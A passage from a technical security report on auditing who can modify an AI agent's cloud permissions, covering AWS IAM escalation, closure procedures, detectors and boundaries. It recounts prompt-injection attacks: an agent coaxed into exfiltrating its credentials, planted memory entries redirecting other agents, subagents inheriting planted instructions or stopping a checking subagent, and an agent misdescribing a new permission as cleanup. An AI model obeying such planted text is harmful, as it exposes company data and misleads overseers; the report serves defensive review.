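Each service's reach includes the reach of any other service its code can call. The formula would overstate the reach of a service that accepts only fixed requests. For example, the refund gateway may have a powerful role, but an agent that calls it can request only the refunds that the gateway's policy permits.

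BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for managing privileged access, notes that an agent allowed to create interpreters can gain even broader access if it also has the iam:PassRole permission, because it can then choose the new interpreter's role.

Running code in a sandbox doesn't fully contain the interpreter's role, because AWS warns that any code or actor in the interpreter's virtual machine can obtain the role's temporary credentials. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, September 2026) reported two flaws in AgentCore's software development kit that could let attackers run commands in these sandboxes and reach the credentials. A reviewer estimating what an interpreter could do to an agent should therefore look at what its role permits and ignore what its usual programs do.

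### AgentCorruption

If an agent is open to the public, anyone on the internet may be able to use its role's permissions. Zenity (2025), a company that sells security software for agents, announced in December 2025 that its product would cover AgentCore. Later that month its research group, Zenity Labs, began telling AWS about problems with the service, and on 8 October 2026 it published them as an attack called AgentCorruption. Zenity says the attack can take over every AgentCore agent in an account and region with one prompt.

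*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a simple agent that researchers built with a tool for making web requests. In a chat, they asked it to fetch its role's temporary credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The credentials worked outside AWS's platform, so the researchers could then use the role from their own computer, without the agent or its model.

What they could do next depended on the role. The default role applied to all AgentCore resources in the region, much like the one that Unit 42 had examined. It let the researchers:

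- find all the other agents and the identifiers of their memories
- download the agents' images, including their source code
- call internal agents that were never meant to be public
- read private conversations
- change conversation histories and long-term memories
- retrieve keys for connected services

The identifiers came from the names of log groups, the containers in which AWS stores logs. Unit 42 had found a memory's identifier in an image. Since there were at least two ways to find the identifier, a company shouldn't rely on keeping it secret.

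The researchers also did what Unit 42 had only described. They wrote entries into other agents' long-term memories, telling those agents to fetch new instructions before every answer from an address the researchers controlled. Stolen credentials expire after some hours, but the entries remained, and each agent's users would have kept talking to what looked like the company's usual assistant. Cancelling the credentials would have ended the researchers' access through the role but left the changed agents running.

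AWS dealt with the two halves of the attack separately:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can be made to reveal its credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
| 14 February | Newly deployed agents use a version of the credential service that is harder to misuse |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
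| 22 June | Zenity checks the default role and finds its permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds that AWS has narrowed the role considerably |

The narrower role no longer lets an agent call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve stored secrets. AWS also restricted other permissions sometime between the last two dates in the table. Roles created from the older default may still have the older permissions, so the reviewer should check the role of each agent that the shop deployed before October 2026. The reviewer should look especially for permissions to create and delete memory events, because they let one agent change another.

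AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. Its spokesperson told reporters that the research shows "expected and documented behavior", Cornelißen reports. AWS is right about the credentials, since its documentation had warned that anything running in the virtual machine could obtain them. But the same page told customers to give the role only the permissions it needs, and no more than its users have. AWS's own default role did not follow that advice, and it departed furthest from it when strangers could use the agent.

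Cornelißen considers only the first step new, because cloud teams have known for years what an attacker can do with a stolen credential that has a broad role. If the role had been written for one agent, the same chat message would have exposed only that agent. It is therefore more useful for the shop to check how broad the role is than whether its agent can resist every possible message.

### Agents that create other agents

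While working on a task, some agents create other agents, called *subagents*, to handle part of it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what subagents receive from their parent agents.

In their model, each subagent b has a role ρ(b), such as planning or retrieval. A function τ gives the resources that each role is authorised to use, including tools and outside services. A secure system should always satisfy the access invariant, a condition that must stay true however many subagents the system creates:

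Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

A subagent whose role is to read email should therefore be able to read email and do nothing else.

OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, breaks this rule by default. Its subagents get every tool except four that manage sessions, so they can run commands, work with files, browse the web and use all installed plugins. A subagent can also fall back on its parent's login profiles, and in practice it receives the parent's chat history.

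Suppose the help-desk agent ran on a framework with these defaults and created a subagent to summarise incoming email. The subagent would be able to edit groups, although it only needs to read email. Comparing its permissions with its parent's would show no escalation, because the parent can edit groups too. But the sender of an email could hide an instruction in it, and the subagent could carry it out directly with the parent's tools. If the subagent could only read, the instruction would have to make it into the summary, and the parent would then have to follow it.

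Cai and colleagues found three other weaknesses, all of which make access harder to control:

- **Inherited memory.** If the parent's memory contains a planted instruction, a subagent that receives the whole memory receives the instruction too, and can pass it to subagents of its own.
- **Outdated memory.** The subagent works from a copy made when it started. If someone removes the planted instruction from the parent, the subagent may still follow it.
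- **Stopping other subagents.** A subagent that holds a continuing conversation can stop another subagent of the same parent, which might be the one that checks for errors or misuse.

The study assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent, so it doesn't measure how easily that happens. It demonstrates working attacks for all four weaknesses against a standard OpenClaw installation and confirms them with models from five more vendors. It attributes the weaknesses to the framework. This is convincing for tool access, because the framework sets which tools a subagent has before the model reads anything. Whether a subagent follows a planted instruction depends more on the model, so a later model might resist some of the attacks even with the same access.

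Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, use subagents only for single tasks. Some of the four weaknesses appeared in all three frameworks, but others can't occur in a framework that lacks the feature they depend on. For example, if a framework doesn't support continuing conversations, they can't be used to stop another subagent.

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each subagent's tools and powers when its parent creates it. The system would check every action against the registry, and nobody could change an entry afterwards. A parent could not give a subagent any tool or power it lacked itself, which resembles the Kubernetes rule for roles. The registry would take its entries from τ, the list of what each role may use. Anyone who can edit that list could decide what future subagents may do, so they would count among those who can change permissions, even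 if they had no rights over any running agent.

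## Combining the findings into one list of people and systems

A reviewer who has searched the cloud account, the company directory and the code repository has several lists of names. Separately they are of limited use, because a route to the agent often starts in one system and ends in another. A short procedure combines them:

1. List the agent's direct modifiers, meaning the people, programs and agents that can change it now.
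2. Add everyone who controls something on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 with the new names until a round adds nobody.

In symbols, if L₀ is the set of direct modifiers, then each round gives

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ { p : p controls some q in Lₖ }

and the reviewer stops when Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ. Mathematicians call the final set the *closure* of L₀. It contains the direct modifiers and the indirect ones.

The result depends on what counts as control. Here, p controls q if p can use q's permissions or decide what q does with them:

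| Kind of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting as q | Taking on a role, or impersonating a service account |
| Issuing q's credentials | Adding a key to an agent's blueprint |
| Changing the code q runs | Editing the branch that a deployment role deploys |
| Joining q, if q is a group | Adding oneself to the group that maintains the agent's policy |
| Instructing q, if q is an agent | Giving work to a coding agent, or writing something it will read |

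The reviewer should also add anyone who can give themselves the right to modify the agent. A contractor who can edit his own role can become a modifier in one step, even if he controls nobody else.

Groups, branches and cloud functions belong on the working list too, because routes pass through them. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free tool that draws an AWS account as a graph of this kind. One route might run from a user to a role, then to a Lambda function, then to the role that function runs under. A list of only users and roles would omit the function that connects them.

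For each name, the reviewer writes down the link that put it on the list and the permission behind that link. Somebody else can then check the entry, and the company knows what to change to remove the name. At the end, the reviewer replaces each group with its members and merges accounts that belong to the same person, so that an engineer with a GitHub username and an AWS role is counted once.

### A counted example

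An insurance company has an agent that settles small claims, and 400 employees use it. Three platform administrators can change the agent's policy in the cloud account. A deployment role can also change the policy, because it applies whatever is on the main branch of a repository.

A ruleset on that repository requires two approvals for each change to the main branch. Its bypass list contains the two repository administrators and a coding agent. The company connected this agent itself and allowed it to write to the main branch. It is not GitHub's own coding agent, which can't merge. The company's agent can't approve changes. Sixty people can instruct it, including the two repository administrators but none of the platform administrators.

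| Round | Who joins the list | Why | People so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 platform administrators and the deployment role | They can change the policy directly | 3 |
| 1 | 2 repository administrators and the coding agent | They can change the main branch without approval | 5 |
| 2 | 58 more people | They can instruct the coding agent | 63 |
| 3 | Nobody | | 63 |

In total, 3 + 60 = 63 people can change the policy on their own, as can the deployment role and the coding agent. Adding up the separate lists would give 3 + 2 + 60 = 65, which counts the two repository administrators twice. The 400 users don't affect the total because using the claims agent doesn't give anyone control over its policy.

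The company now makes three changes, one after another:

| Change | People who can still change the policy alone |
|---|---|
| None yet | 63 |
| Take the coding agent off the bypass list | 5 |
| Take the 2 repository administrators off it too | 5 |
| Move the ruleset to the organisation, which the 3 platform administrators own | 3 |

Removing the coding agent has by far the largest effect, because 58 people had no other route. Removing the repository administrators achieves nothing while the ruleset belongs to the repository, because they can put themselves back on the ruleset's bypass list.

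The order also matters, because if the company had moved the ruleset first and copied its bypass list unchanged, all 63 people would have kept their power.

These totals assume that no other route exists. This means that nobody else can reset these people's passwords, join the group that instructs the coding agent, control the machine that runs deployments, or start a deployment from another branch. It also means that the coding agent reads nothing an outsider has written. Few real companies could meet all these conditions. Company directory administrators alone would usually add several names.

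### Why the procedure ends

A fixed configuration has a finite number of principals. Every round before the last adds at least one of them, and the procedure never removes any. If there are n principals and d of them are direct modifiers, the reviewer needs at most

n − d + 1

rounds, including the one that adds nobody. If none of the insurer's 400 users has another part in the example, there are 465 principals, four of them direct modifiers, so the limit is 462 rounds. The procedure took three.

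Once the links are known, a computer can work out even a large company's list quickly, because it has to follow each link only once. This does not contradict Harrison and colleagues' undecidability proof, which depends on commands that keep creating new subjects.

Real configurations change, however. SpecterOps points out that a role that trusts a whole AWS account can in practice trust every principal in it, including principals created after the policy. If the insurer's deployment role trusted its account this way, a new employee could become a modifier on her first day without any change to the role. The reviewer should therefore date the list and redo it when accounts, groups or policies change.

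### People who may not belong on the list

The procedure can list people who couldn't change the agent in practice. One cause is an unmet prerequisite, such as a permissions boundary that cancels a grant. AWSHound reduces this problem by working out each principal's effective permissions before it draws any links.

The tool records 156 kinds of link, but when it searches for a path it follows only the 36 that count as usable routes. For example, a role's trust policy may name a developer who has no permission to take on the role. The tool records that trust but doesn't treat it as a route.

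AWSHound doesn't follow permission to decrypt with a key, because decrypting normally gives someone data, not control of another account. But if the encrypted data includes the agent's password, someone who decrypts it gains control of the agent's account. The reviewer has to add that link by hand, because AWSHound shows who can read a stored secret but never reads the secret itself.

Some conditions are impossible to check in advance. A policy may allow a change only from the office network or only after a second sign-in step, and neither fact is known until someone sends the request. The SpecterOps tool resolves this uncertainty in the attacker's favour, so it keeps a permission whose condition might be true and ignores a prohibition whose condition might be false. The list is therefore more likely to include someone who cannot make the change than to omit someone who can, which is the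 better error for this kind of review.

The number of extra names that are wrong depends on the company. Shevrin and Margalit (2023) made similar assumptions when they examined a large financial institution's AWS accounts in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*. None of the routes they found depended on an outside condition. A company that relies heavily on network restrictions could get a different result.

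The 58 people who can only instruct the coding agent are a harder case, because the agent might refuse to change the claims policy. They still belong on the list, since the model's refusal depends on how someone words the request. *Conflux* (2026), a paper on preventing agents from exceeding their users' permissions, gives a definition that supports counting them. If I(a) is the set of people who influenced an action a, and P(u, a) means that person u may perform it, then the action is an escalation when

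∃ u ∈ I(a) such that not P(u, a)

The definition applies even if only one person involved lacks permission. It also covers someone who writes nothing to the agent but controls which messages reach it. At the insurer, this might be an employee who sets the filters on the coding agent's inbox.

### People the procedure can miss

Some routes require several permissions, none of which is enough alone. AWSHound's developers give the example of a principal that can create roles, attach policies to them and assume them. It can create a new role, make it an administrator and use it. AWSHound draws this combination as a single link, while a graph with one link for each permission would leave the reader to combine all three.

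The permissions may also come from different documents. In 2021, Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* found that Cloudsplaining examined one policy at a time. It could therefore miss someone who received iam:PassRole from one policy and permission to start a virtual machine from another. The reviewer should collect each person's permissions from every source before looking for links.

Creating new accounts can defeat a search that considers only existing ones. Shevrin and Margalit describe a department administrator's role that may create and edit roles for its own department but may not edit itself. A confidential file store admits only roles from another department. The administrator can still reach the files in five steps:

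1. Create a new role in the department.
2. Give the new role permission to manage file stores.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the policy that protects the confidential files.
5. Read the files.

The administrator could also use the first three steps against an AI agent, by giving the new role permission to edit the agent's policy. So anyone who can create a principal, choose its permissions and act as that principal belongs on the list from the first round.

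The fourth step adds access by removing a protection, so the reviewer will miss it unless they have included rights to remove protections. Attaching a policy may also give someone one permission but take away another, possibly one they need for the next step. The procedure only adds names, so it doesn't account for lost permissions.

Tracking permission gains and losses exactly is much harder. *CloudLens* (2024) proves that finding an attack path is NP-hard in its model of cloud permissions, so no known method is fast in every case. For most reviews, a quick list with a few extra names is more useful than an exact search that may not finish.

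### People acting together

The total of 63 counts people who can act alone. After the insurer's three changes, only the platform administrators can, but two of the 60 people who instruct the coding agent might still be able to make a change together. One could ask the agent to propose a higher claims limit, and both could then approve the proposal. That would provide the two approvals the ruleset requires, and the deployment role would apply the change.

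If all 60 people may approve changes, including ones they requested, any two of them could have the coding agent write a change and then approve it themselves. There are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 such pairs. Without the agent, it would take three people, one to write the change and two others to approve it, so the agent replaces one of the people whose agreement the company wanted. If the ruleset required only one approval, any of the 60 could request a change and approve it without involving anyone else.

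*Conflux* treats collusion between people who each have permission as a separate policy question. This seems right, since most companies accept that two or three employees can do together what one can't. The reviewer should still state how many people each route requires. Software can help if it allows several starting points, as Shevrin and Margalit's method does when an analyst assumes an attacker controls more than one account.

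The procedure should catch a single person who controls two accounts, because this does not require collusion. Suppose a rule requires approval from someone other than the author, and an employee can reset the password of a colleague who has approval rights. She can write a change, then log in to his account and approve it. To find such cases, the reviewer lists every account each person controls and checks whether those accounts together could satisfy the rule.

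### Links between systems

Routes that cross between systems are easy to miss because different teams usually review the two ends. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes an intrusion that Google Cloud reported. Attackers who had gained access to a company's GitHub account found a service account's token among its stored secrets. They used the service account to take on an AWS role through the trust between GitHub and AWS, which gave them access to the production systems.

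SpecterOps (2026) adds that the attack began with a malicious software package on a developer's computer. Within 72 hours, the attackers had copied production data, destroyed infrastructure and made private repositories public. A review of the AWS account could have found the role, but not the developer whose computer gave the attackers a path to it.

The company also reports that at one client, any employee with an account in Okta, a sign-in service, could take over critical repositories and privileged cloud roles. A list of that client's named cloud administrators would have left out all the other employees who could do this. This is a vendor's account of a single client, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

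In the combined graph, the link from GitHub to a cloud role should start at the repository, branch or environment that the role's trust policy accepts, as in SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation*. The insurer's link starts at the main branch.

A single store of credentials can give access to many systems. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes a scanner that looked for passwords and keys left in code. Its alerts contained credentials for several systems, so anyone who could read the alerts could reach all of those systems. A reviewer should therefore add the readers of such alerts to the list, even though the scanner is a security tool.

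Commercial tools have begun to combine these systems. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (July 2026) reported that SpecterOps's main product could show AWS, GitHub, Okta and Entra, including Entra's agent identities, in one graph. SpecterOps was still planning to add Bedrock, so a reviewer might have to enter the links to an AgentCore agent by hand. The free AWSHound doesn't collect assignments from IAM Identity Center, so its graph can include a role without showing which employees may use it.

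### How TAC automates the search

Within AWS, software can do much of this work. Hu and Wang (2026), in *TAC*, a paper they first posted in 2023, describe a detector that applies the same idea of repeating a rule until nothing changes. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that let permissions spread from one principal or service to another. They grouped the results into 219 templates in five categories:

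| Category | How someone gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Asking AWS to grant them | Attaching a policy to oneself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Having another service make the request | Updating a CloudFormation template that changes a function's role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Joining something that has them | Adding a user to a group | 6 |
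| Code execution | Running code under another identity | Replacing a Lambda function's code | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Creating or resetting a credential | Issuing a key for another user | 7 |

Each template names a type of source, a type of recipient and the operations that can connect them. In one template, for instance, permissions can spread from any group to any user through the operation AddUserToGroup. Because a template covers every source and recipient of the types it names, Hu and Wang didn't need to describe each operation's effects separately.

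TAC uses the templates to build a *permission flow graph*. Its points are users, groups, roles and services, and its arrows show where permissions could spread. An arrow is enabled if they spread along it now, and disabled if someone would first have to perform an operation. If A(e) is the set of permissions that e has, each round replaces it with

A′(e) = A(e) ∪ A(e₁) ∪ … ∪ A(eₘ)

where e₁ to eₘ are the points with enabled arrows to e. TAC repeats this until no set grows, which is the graph's *fixed point*. It then checks whether the suspected attacker has gained a permission that enables another arrow. If so, it enables the arrow and calculates again. TAC reports an escalation if the attacker obtains the permission it is looking for.

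Hu and Wang illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records:

1. The attacker controls a virtual machine that runs under one role.
2. The machine inherits that role's permissions, including permission to take on a second role.
3. The arrow from the second role to the machine is disabled, because the machine hasn't taken on that role yet.
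4. TAC enables the arrow and repeats the calculation.
5. The machine now has the second role's permission to read files, so TAC reports an escalation.

The calculation always ends because, as in the reviewer's procedure, the number of permissions is finite and no set shrinks. It takes polynomial time. On the largest real configuration tested, with 251 principals and services and 27,939 connections, it finished within 40 seconds.

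TAC works in the opposite direction from the reviewer's procedure: it starts with one suspected attacker and one permission, and checks whether the attacker can obtain that permission. To list the principals that can change an agent, a reviewer would run TAC for each combination of a principal and a permission that allows such a change.

### How TAC compares with other detectors

Hu and Wang built a benchmark of 2,500 tasks, each an AWS configuration that contains an escalation. They used 2,000 to train a second version of TAC and kept 500 for testing. They also tested on the 31 paths in the IAM Vulnerable practice environment and two real configurations from a cloud security startup, for a total of 533 test tasks.

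They compared TAC with PMapper, Cloudsplaining and Pacu, a toolkit for testing AWS security that searches for 21 known patterns. These are the escalations that each one found:

| Detector | Synthetic tasks (500) | IAM Vulnerable (31) | Real configurations (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 500 (100%) | 31 (100%) | 2 |
| PMapper | 440 (88%) | 22 (71%) | 0 |
| Pacu | 400 (80%) | 21 (68%) | 0 |
| Cloudsplaining | 370 (74%) | 19 (61%) | 0 |

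The older tools' results on IAM Vulnerable are credible because Bishop Fox found the same totals of 22, 21 and 19 in September 2021. They are also consistent with Datadog Security Labs' finding that free tools missed 42% of its catalogue.

TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini model wrote the synthetic tasks using AWS's documentation and published research on escalation, and Hu and Wang drew on the same kinds of source for their templates. If those sources all omit a type of escalation, it will be missing from both the templates and the test. Hu and Wang checked every task by hand, which ensures that the escalations are real but not that they are typical.

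The TAC paper argues that TAC was not tailored to any one test set because it succeeded on three separate ones. But an AI model generated the synthetic set using all 31 tasks from IAM Vulnerable, the public set, as source material, so those two sets are not independent.

The synthetic tasks may also make little use of most templates. According to Hu and Wang, PMapper can't detect permission delegation, code execution or credential takeover. These categories contain 198 of TAC's 219 templates, yet PMapper found the escalation in 440 of the 500 synthetic tasks. If their description of PMapper is correct, at least 88% of the tasks could be solved without any of those 198 templates.

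That description is probably too harsh, though. NCC Group, which makes PMapper, says in *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update* that the tool analyses the roles of Lambda functions and escalation through commands sent to virtual machines. Bishop Fox found that PMapper could detect someone replacing a function's code or creating a key for another user. In April 2026, haitmg.pl found that it missed both but detected commands sent to virtual machines, which are also a form of code execution.

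PMapper's totals also differ between tests. It found 22 of 31 IAM Vulnerable paths in Hu and Wang's test, but 14 of 32 in haitmg.pl's test of nearly the same set. The two tests may have counted detections differently, since PMapper reports who can become an administrator but doesn't name each method. PMapper was last released in January 2022 and needs a workaround to run on recent versions of Python. Before using any of these tools, a reviewer should test it on a few known routes in a practice account.

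### False alarms

All 533 tasks contain an escalation, so a program that reported one in every account without checking would have missed none. Hu and Wang measured only missed escalations, reasoning that all four tools report a path only if each step is provably possible.

Bishop Fox's tests contradict this for the older tools. None of the tools it examined could fully evaluate conditions in policies. Pacu and Cloudsplaining also ignored limits on which resources a permission covered, so they might flag someone who could edit only a harmless policy. Bishop Fox still recommends them for finding as many potential routes as possible, including some that nobody can use yet.

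For TAC, the claim follows from its design, because TAC has to produce the sequence of steps. But the claim is only as reliable as TAC's model of AWS. Testing TAC on safe configurations would show whether that model permits steps that AWS would refuse.

### Evidence from real companies

Two real configurations are too few to estimate how often TAC would succeed elsewhere. A detector that finds half of all such escalations would have a one-in-four chance of finding both. Both configurations also contained paths of at least five steps, which suit TAC better than they suit tools that look for short patterns.

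Long paths may be uncommon. In the financial institution that Shevrin and Margalit studied, a security team asked their tool 141 questions about who could reach particular data. The organisation had about 100 AWS accounts that were not yet in production use. The tool found routes for 99 of the questions:

- About 60% of the routes took a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were meant to have access.
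- Only two routes took five steps.
- About half of all the findings needed fixing.

For the other 42 questions, the tool found no route within ten steps, though longer routes may exist. These figures describe one organisation, but they suggest that a reviewer should check short routes carefully before buying software to find long ones.

The study also found that changing one policy was usually enough to remove most of the routes to a target, much as removing the coding agent took 58 people off the insurer's list. One error, which would have been hard to find by eye, came from a policy that someone had copied from another account without changing the account number. The policy appeared to forbid a role from performing certain actions, but it named the role in the old account, so the role with the same name in the new account could still perform them.

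### Reviews by outsiders, and systems outside AWS

Hu and Wang's second version of TAC is for outside auditors who may not get to see a company's full configuration. The company chooses which users, roles and services to reveal. TAC then sends queries about whether particular ones have particular permissions, which the company can decline to answer. With up to 100 queries, TAC found 73% of the escalations in the synthetic tasks, and it found both real ones within 60 queries.

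Hu and Wang simulated the company's answers, which were always true. A real employee might answer wrongly or decline the questions that matter most. An auditor who finds a route by asking such questions can rely on it if the answers were correct, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

TAC covers only AWS. Hu and Wang expect the method to work for Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes once someone writes templates for them, but they haven't tested this. A company would also need templates for approval rules, bypass lists and agents that follow instructions. At the insurer, an AWS tool could find the three platform administrators and the deployment role. The other 60 people reach the policy through GitHub and don't need AWS accounts.

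## Limiting and monitoring changes to an agent's access

Once a company knows who can change an agent, it can shorten the list and limit what the remaining people and programs can do. Its five main options, from strongest to weakest, are to take modification rights away from its agents, cap what they can grant, let them only propose changes, require two people for each change, and grant administrative rights for a few hours at a time.

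### Taking the right away

An agent without modification rights can't misuse them, whatever instructions it gets from a user or in an email. The shop could remove its help-desk agent's right to edit groups and have the agent open a ticket for a staff member instead.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft limits more than 20 agents that help run network equipment in hundreds of datacentres. The agents can diagnose a faulty device but can't change its settings. When an agent finds a fix, it hands the work to a *playbook*, a fixed series of steps that engineers have written and tested.

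Over eight months, the system recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and checks averaged about 3 milliseconds. Malik and colleagues measured their own system, and their figures would omit any unauthorised change that nobody recognised as one.

The agents are described as read-only, but according to their table of permissions, they can also write to telemetry and to corporate development services. If staff call an agent read-only, a reviewer should ask which services it can write to, because one of those services may hold the agent's own policies.

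Under this limit, the agent can't finish any job that requires a change of access. When the limit fails, it is usually because the agent later regains the right to change access, through a shared role or a hurried fix. An explicit denial in the agent's role protects against this, if it is complete. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) gives instructions for an agent that looks for unused AWS permissions, with a denial that supposedly covers every IAM write. But the denial lists operations by their first word, such as Put, Attach and Create, which leaves out SetDefaultPolicyVersion and AddUserToGroup. If somebody later allowed this agent to perform all IAM operations, it could switch a managed policy back to a broader version. Denying everything except a list of read operations would be safer.

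### Capping what the agent can grant

Some agents have to create roles. Suppose the shop's coding agent sets up a role for each new tool. A permissions boundary can cap all these roles, since AWS refuses anything outside a role's boundary even if the role's policies allow it. The cap holds only if the agent can't create a role without it, remove it or rewrite it:

| What the company wants | How AWS enforces it | What the agent could do otherwise |
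|---|---|---|
| Every new role carries the boundary | Allow CreateRole only if the iam:PermissionsBoundary condition names that boundary | Create a role with no cap |
| The agent adds policies only to capped roles | Put the same condition on PutRolePolicy and AttachRolePolicy | Add permissions to an older role that has no boundary |
| The boundary stays on the role | Deny DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary, and allow PutRolePermissionsBoundary only for the same boundary | Create a capped role and then remove the cap |
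| The boundary's text stays the same | Deny CreatePolicyVersion, SetDefaultPolicyVersion, DeletePolicyVersion and DeletePolicy on it | Loosen the cap for every role at once |

However many roles the agent creates, the policies it writes can't give any of them permissions that the boundary doesn't allow. A reviewer can therefore learn the most those policies could grant by reading only the boundary document.

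AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* includes a sample policy for developers who create roles. The sample doesn't let developers add policies to roles, so a company that also grants that permission has to add the condition in the table's second row.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example of a similar pattern for users. An administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users, but only with a certain boundary. Zhang tries to create a user called Nikhil with a policy that gives full access to IAM, but forgets the boundary, and AWS refuses the request. Zhang tries again with the boundary, and AWS creates the user. Nikhil can change his own password, but the boundary stops him from creating users or editing policies, even though his policy allows both.

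María gives Zhang a different boundary from the one his users get. Zhang can add policies only to users who have the users' boundary, so he can't add any to himself. The shop should do the same for its coding agent's role.

The example also shows three weaknesses to check for:

- **New users can do more than their creator.** Zhang can't open stored files, but he can create a user who can. AWS says that María is in effect trusting him with those files. The boundary should therefore contain only permissions that the shop would accept the agent having itself.
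- **Credentials get around the cap.** Zhang may reset passwords and create keys for every user except María. If the company has a second administrator, Zhang could create a key for her and act without any cap. An agent that creates roles shouldn't have these permissions at all.
- **A resource's own policy can bypass the boundary.** This applies to individual role sessions as well as to users, so the boundary should explicitly deny access to the shop's most sensitive data.

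The pattern also doesn't prevent changes to existing code. If the coding agent may use UpdateFunctionCode, it can still replace a program that runs under an older role.

Most of the effort goes into writing and maintaining the boundary, which can't be longer than 6,144 characters. Each role can have only one, so AWS suggests separate boundaries for different business functions. Boundaries usually fail because older roles don't have one or because staff loosen them whenever they block something.

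AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of its guidance on agents, recommends a boundary on every agent role and rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high. It lists four common mistakes:

- giving agents broad policies for convenience
- using long-lived keys instead of temporary credentials
- leaving out boundaries, so that agents can edit policies and raise their own privileges
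- adding permissions after access errors without asking whether the agent should have them

According to the guidance, an agent can't exceed its boundary even if someone modifies its policies, but this holds only as long as no one removes or loosens the boundary itself. The guidance's steps don't include the denials that prevent such changes, so a reviewer who finds a boundary on every agent role still has to check who can remove or edit each one.

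### Letting the agent propose changes

Under a weaker limit, the agent opens a pull request with a policy change, a person approves it, and a deployment role applies it. The agent doesn't need permission to change the live policy, but a bad change can still go live if the approver misses the problem.

Requiring human approval slows agents down. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users think it defeats the purpose of automation, because agents are constantly waiting. How long they wait depends partly on who approves. Malik and colleagues report that at Microsoft, the median policy change took 5.3 days when a central team handled the changes, and 0.8 days after each tool's own team took over. They acknowledge that these teams may lack the security expertise to write correct policies.

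When approval fails, it is usually because the approver read the agent's summary instead of the change itself. A planted instruction could make an agent describe a new permission as cleanup, so the approver needs to see the exact difference between the old and new policies. The company also has to protect the repository's main branch, because an agent that has write access so it can propose changes could otherwise commit them to that branch directly.

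### Agents that have to write policies

One objection to these limits is that infrastructure agents need to write policies to do their job. Deploying a new service usually means creating a role and giving it permissions, and an agent that needs a person for each new role saves little work.

One reply is that proposals are enough if software checks them first and people review only the changes that matter. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes CheckNoNewAccess, a check that compares an old policy with a new one. In one example, the old policy lets users start and stop only virtual machines labelled with their own names. The new policy drops that restriction and fails the check because users could stop anyone's machine.

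According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check turns policies into logical statements and uses solvers to determine whether the new policy allows anything the old one didn't. It doesn't rely on matching text or reading past activity. If the result is inconclusive, the check reports a failure, so a pass is strong evidence that the new document grants no more than the old one.

Comparing a proposed policy with the old one works well for an agent that only removes permissions. DevToCash's agent, for example, can't open a pull request unless its proposed policy passes this check. But an infrastructure agent often has to add permissions, and the check fails every time it does.

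The company can instead compare each proposal with a *reference policy*, which sets out the most it will accept without a person's decision. If N is what the proposed policy allows and M is what the reference policy allows, the change can go ahead automatically when

N ⊆ M

and otherwise needs approval. The coding agent could then let a new tool write logs without waiting, while a request for access to payroll would go to a person. In AWS's example, the reference policy forbids passing certain sensitive roles, and a second check, CheckAccessNotGranted, looks for a list of forbidden operations.

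It would be wrong to treat a pass as proof that a change is safe, however, because the check leaves out a great deal:

- **Other policies.** AWS says the check considers only the documents it receives. It won't notice that someone has deleted a role's boundary or removed a denial from another policy.
- **Trust policies, unless someone submits them separately.** AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* explains that the check compares two documents of the same type, and it treats a role's trust policy as a resource policy.
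- **Facts about the company.** The check can't tell whether an account belongs to the company's organisation.
- **Changes outside IAM.** The shop's refund limit is in a Cedar policy, so the check wouldn't examine a rise from $1,000 to $100,000. It also ignores group members, program code and an agent's memory.
- **Old mistakes.** If the previous policy already allowed too much, a new version that allows the same amount passes.

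Checking each policy separately can miss access that policies grant in combination. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a role called Ace that tries to read a file store in another account. The store's policy grants access to Ace's whole account without naming Ace, and Ace's own policy allows it to read the store. Together, the two policies lead AWS to permit the request, but an analysis of the store's policy alone would show that Ace has no access. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that analyses several types of policy together, and AWS uses the tool in its own applications.

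Proposals and checks therefore answer the objection well for routine permissions, as long as a boundary remains in place. The boundary is needed because it limits a role even when someone has edited the role's policies directly, while the checks cover only changes that go through the pipeline.

### Requiring two people

Requiring two people to approve a change protects against one careless or dishonest person who can modify the agent. A GitHub ruleset can enforce this, preferably at organisation level so that repository administrators can't reduce the number of approvals required. In Microsoft's system, several people must approve a change to production, and their approval covers only that one operation. Agents can't start the approval process.

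Requiring two people to approve a change means that both have to be available, including at night. When this rule fails, it is usually because the two approvals aren't independent. Someone may control a colleague's account, or ask an agent to write a change and then approve it herself. To prevent people from using agents this way, the company can treat whoever instructed the agent as the author of the change and refuse to count approvals from agents.

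### Granting rights for a limited time

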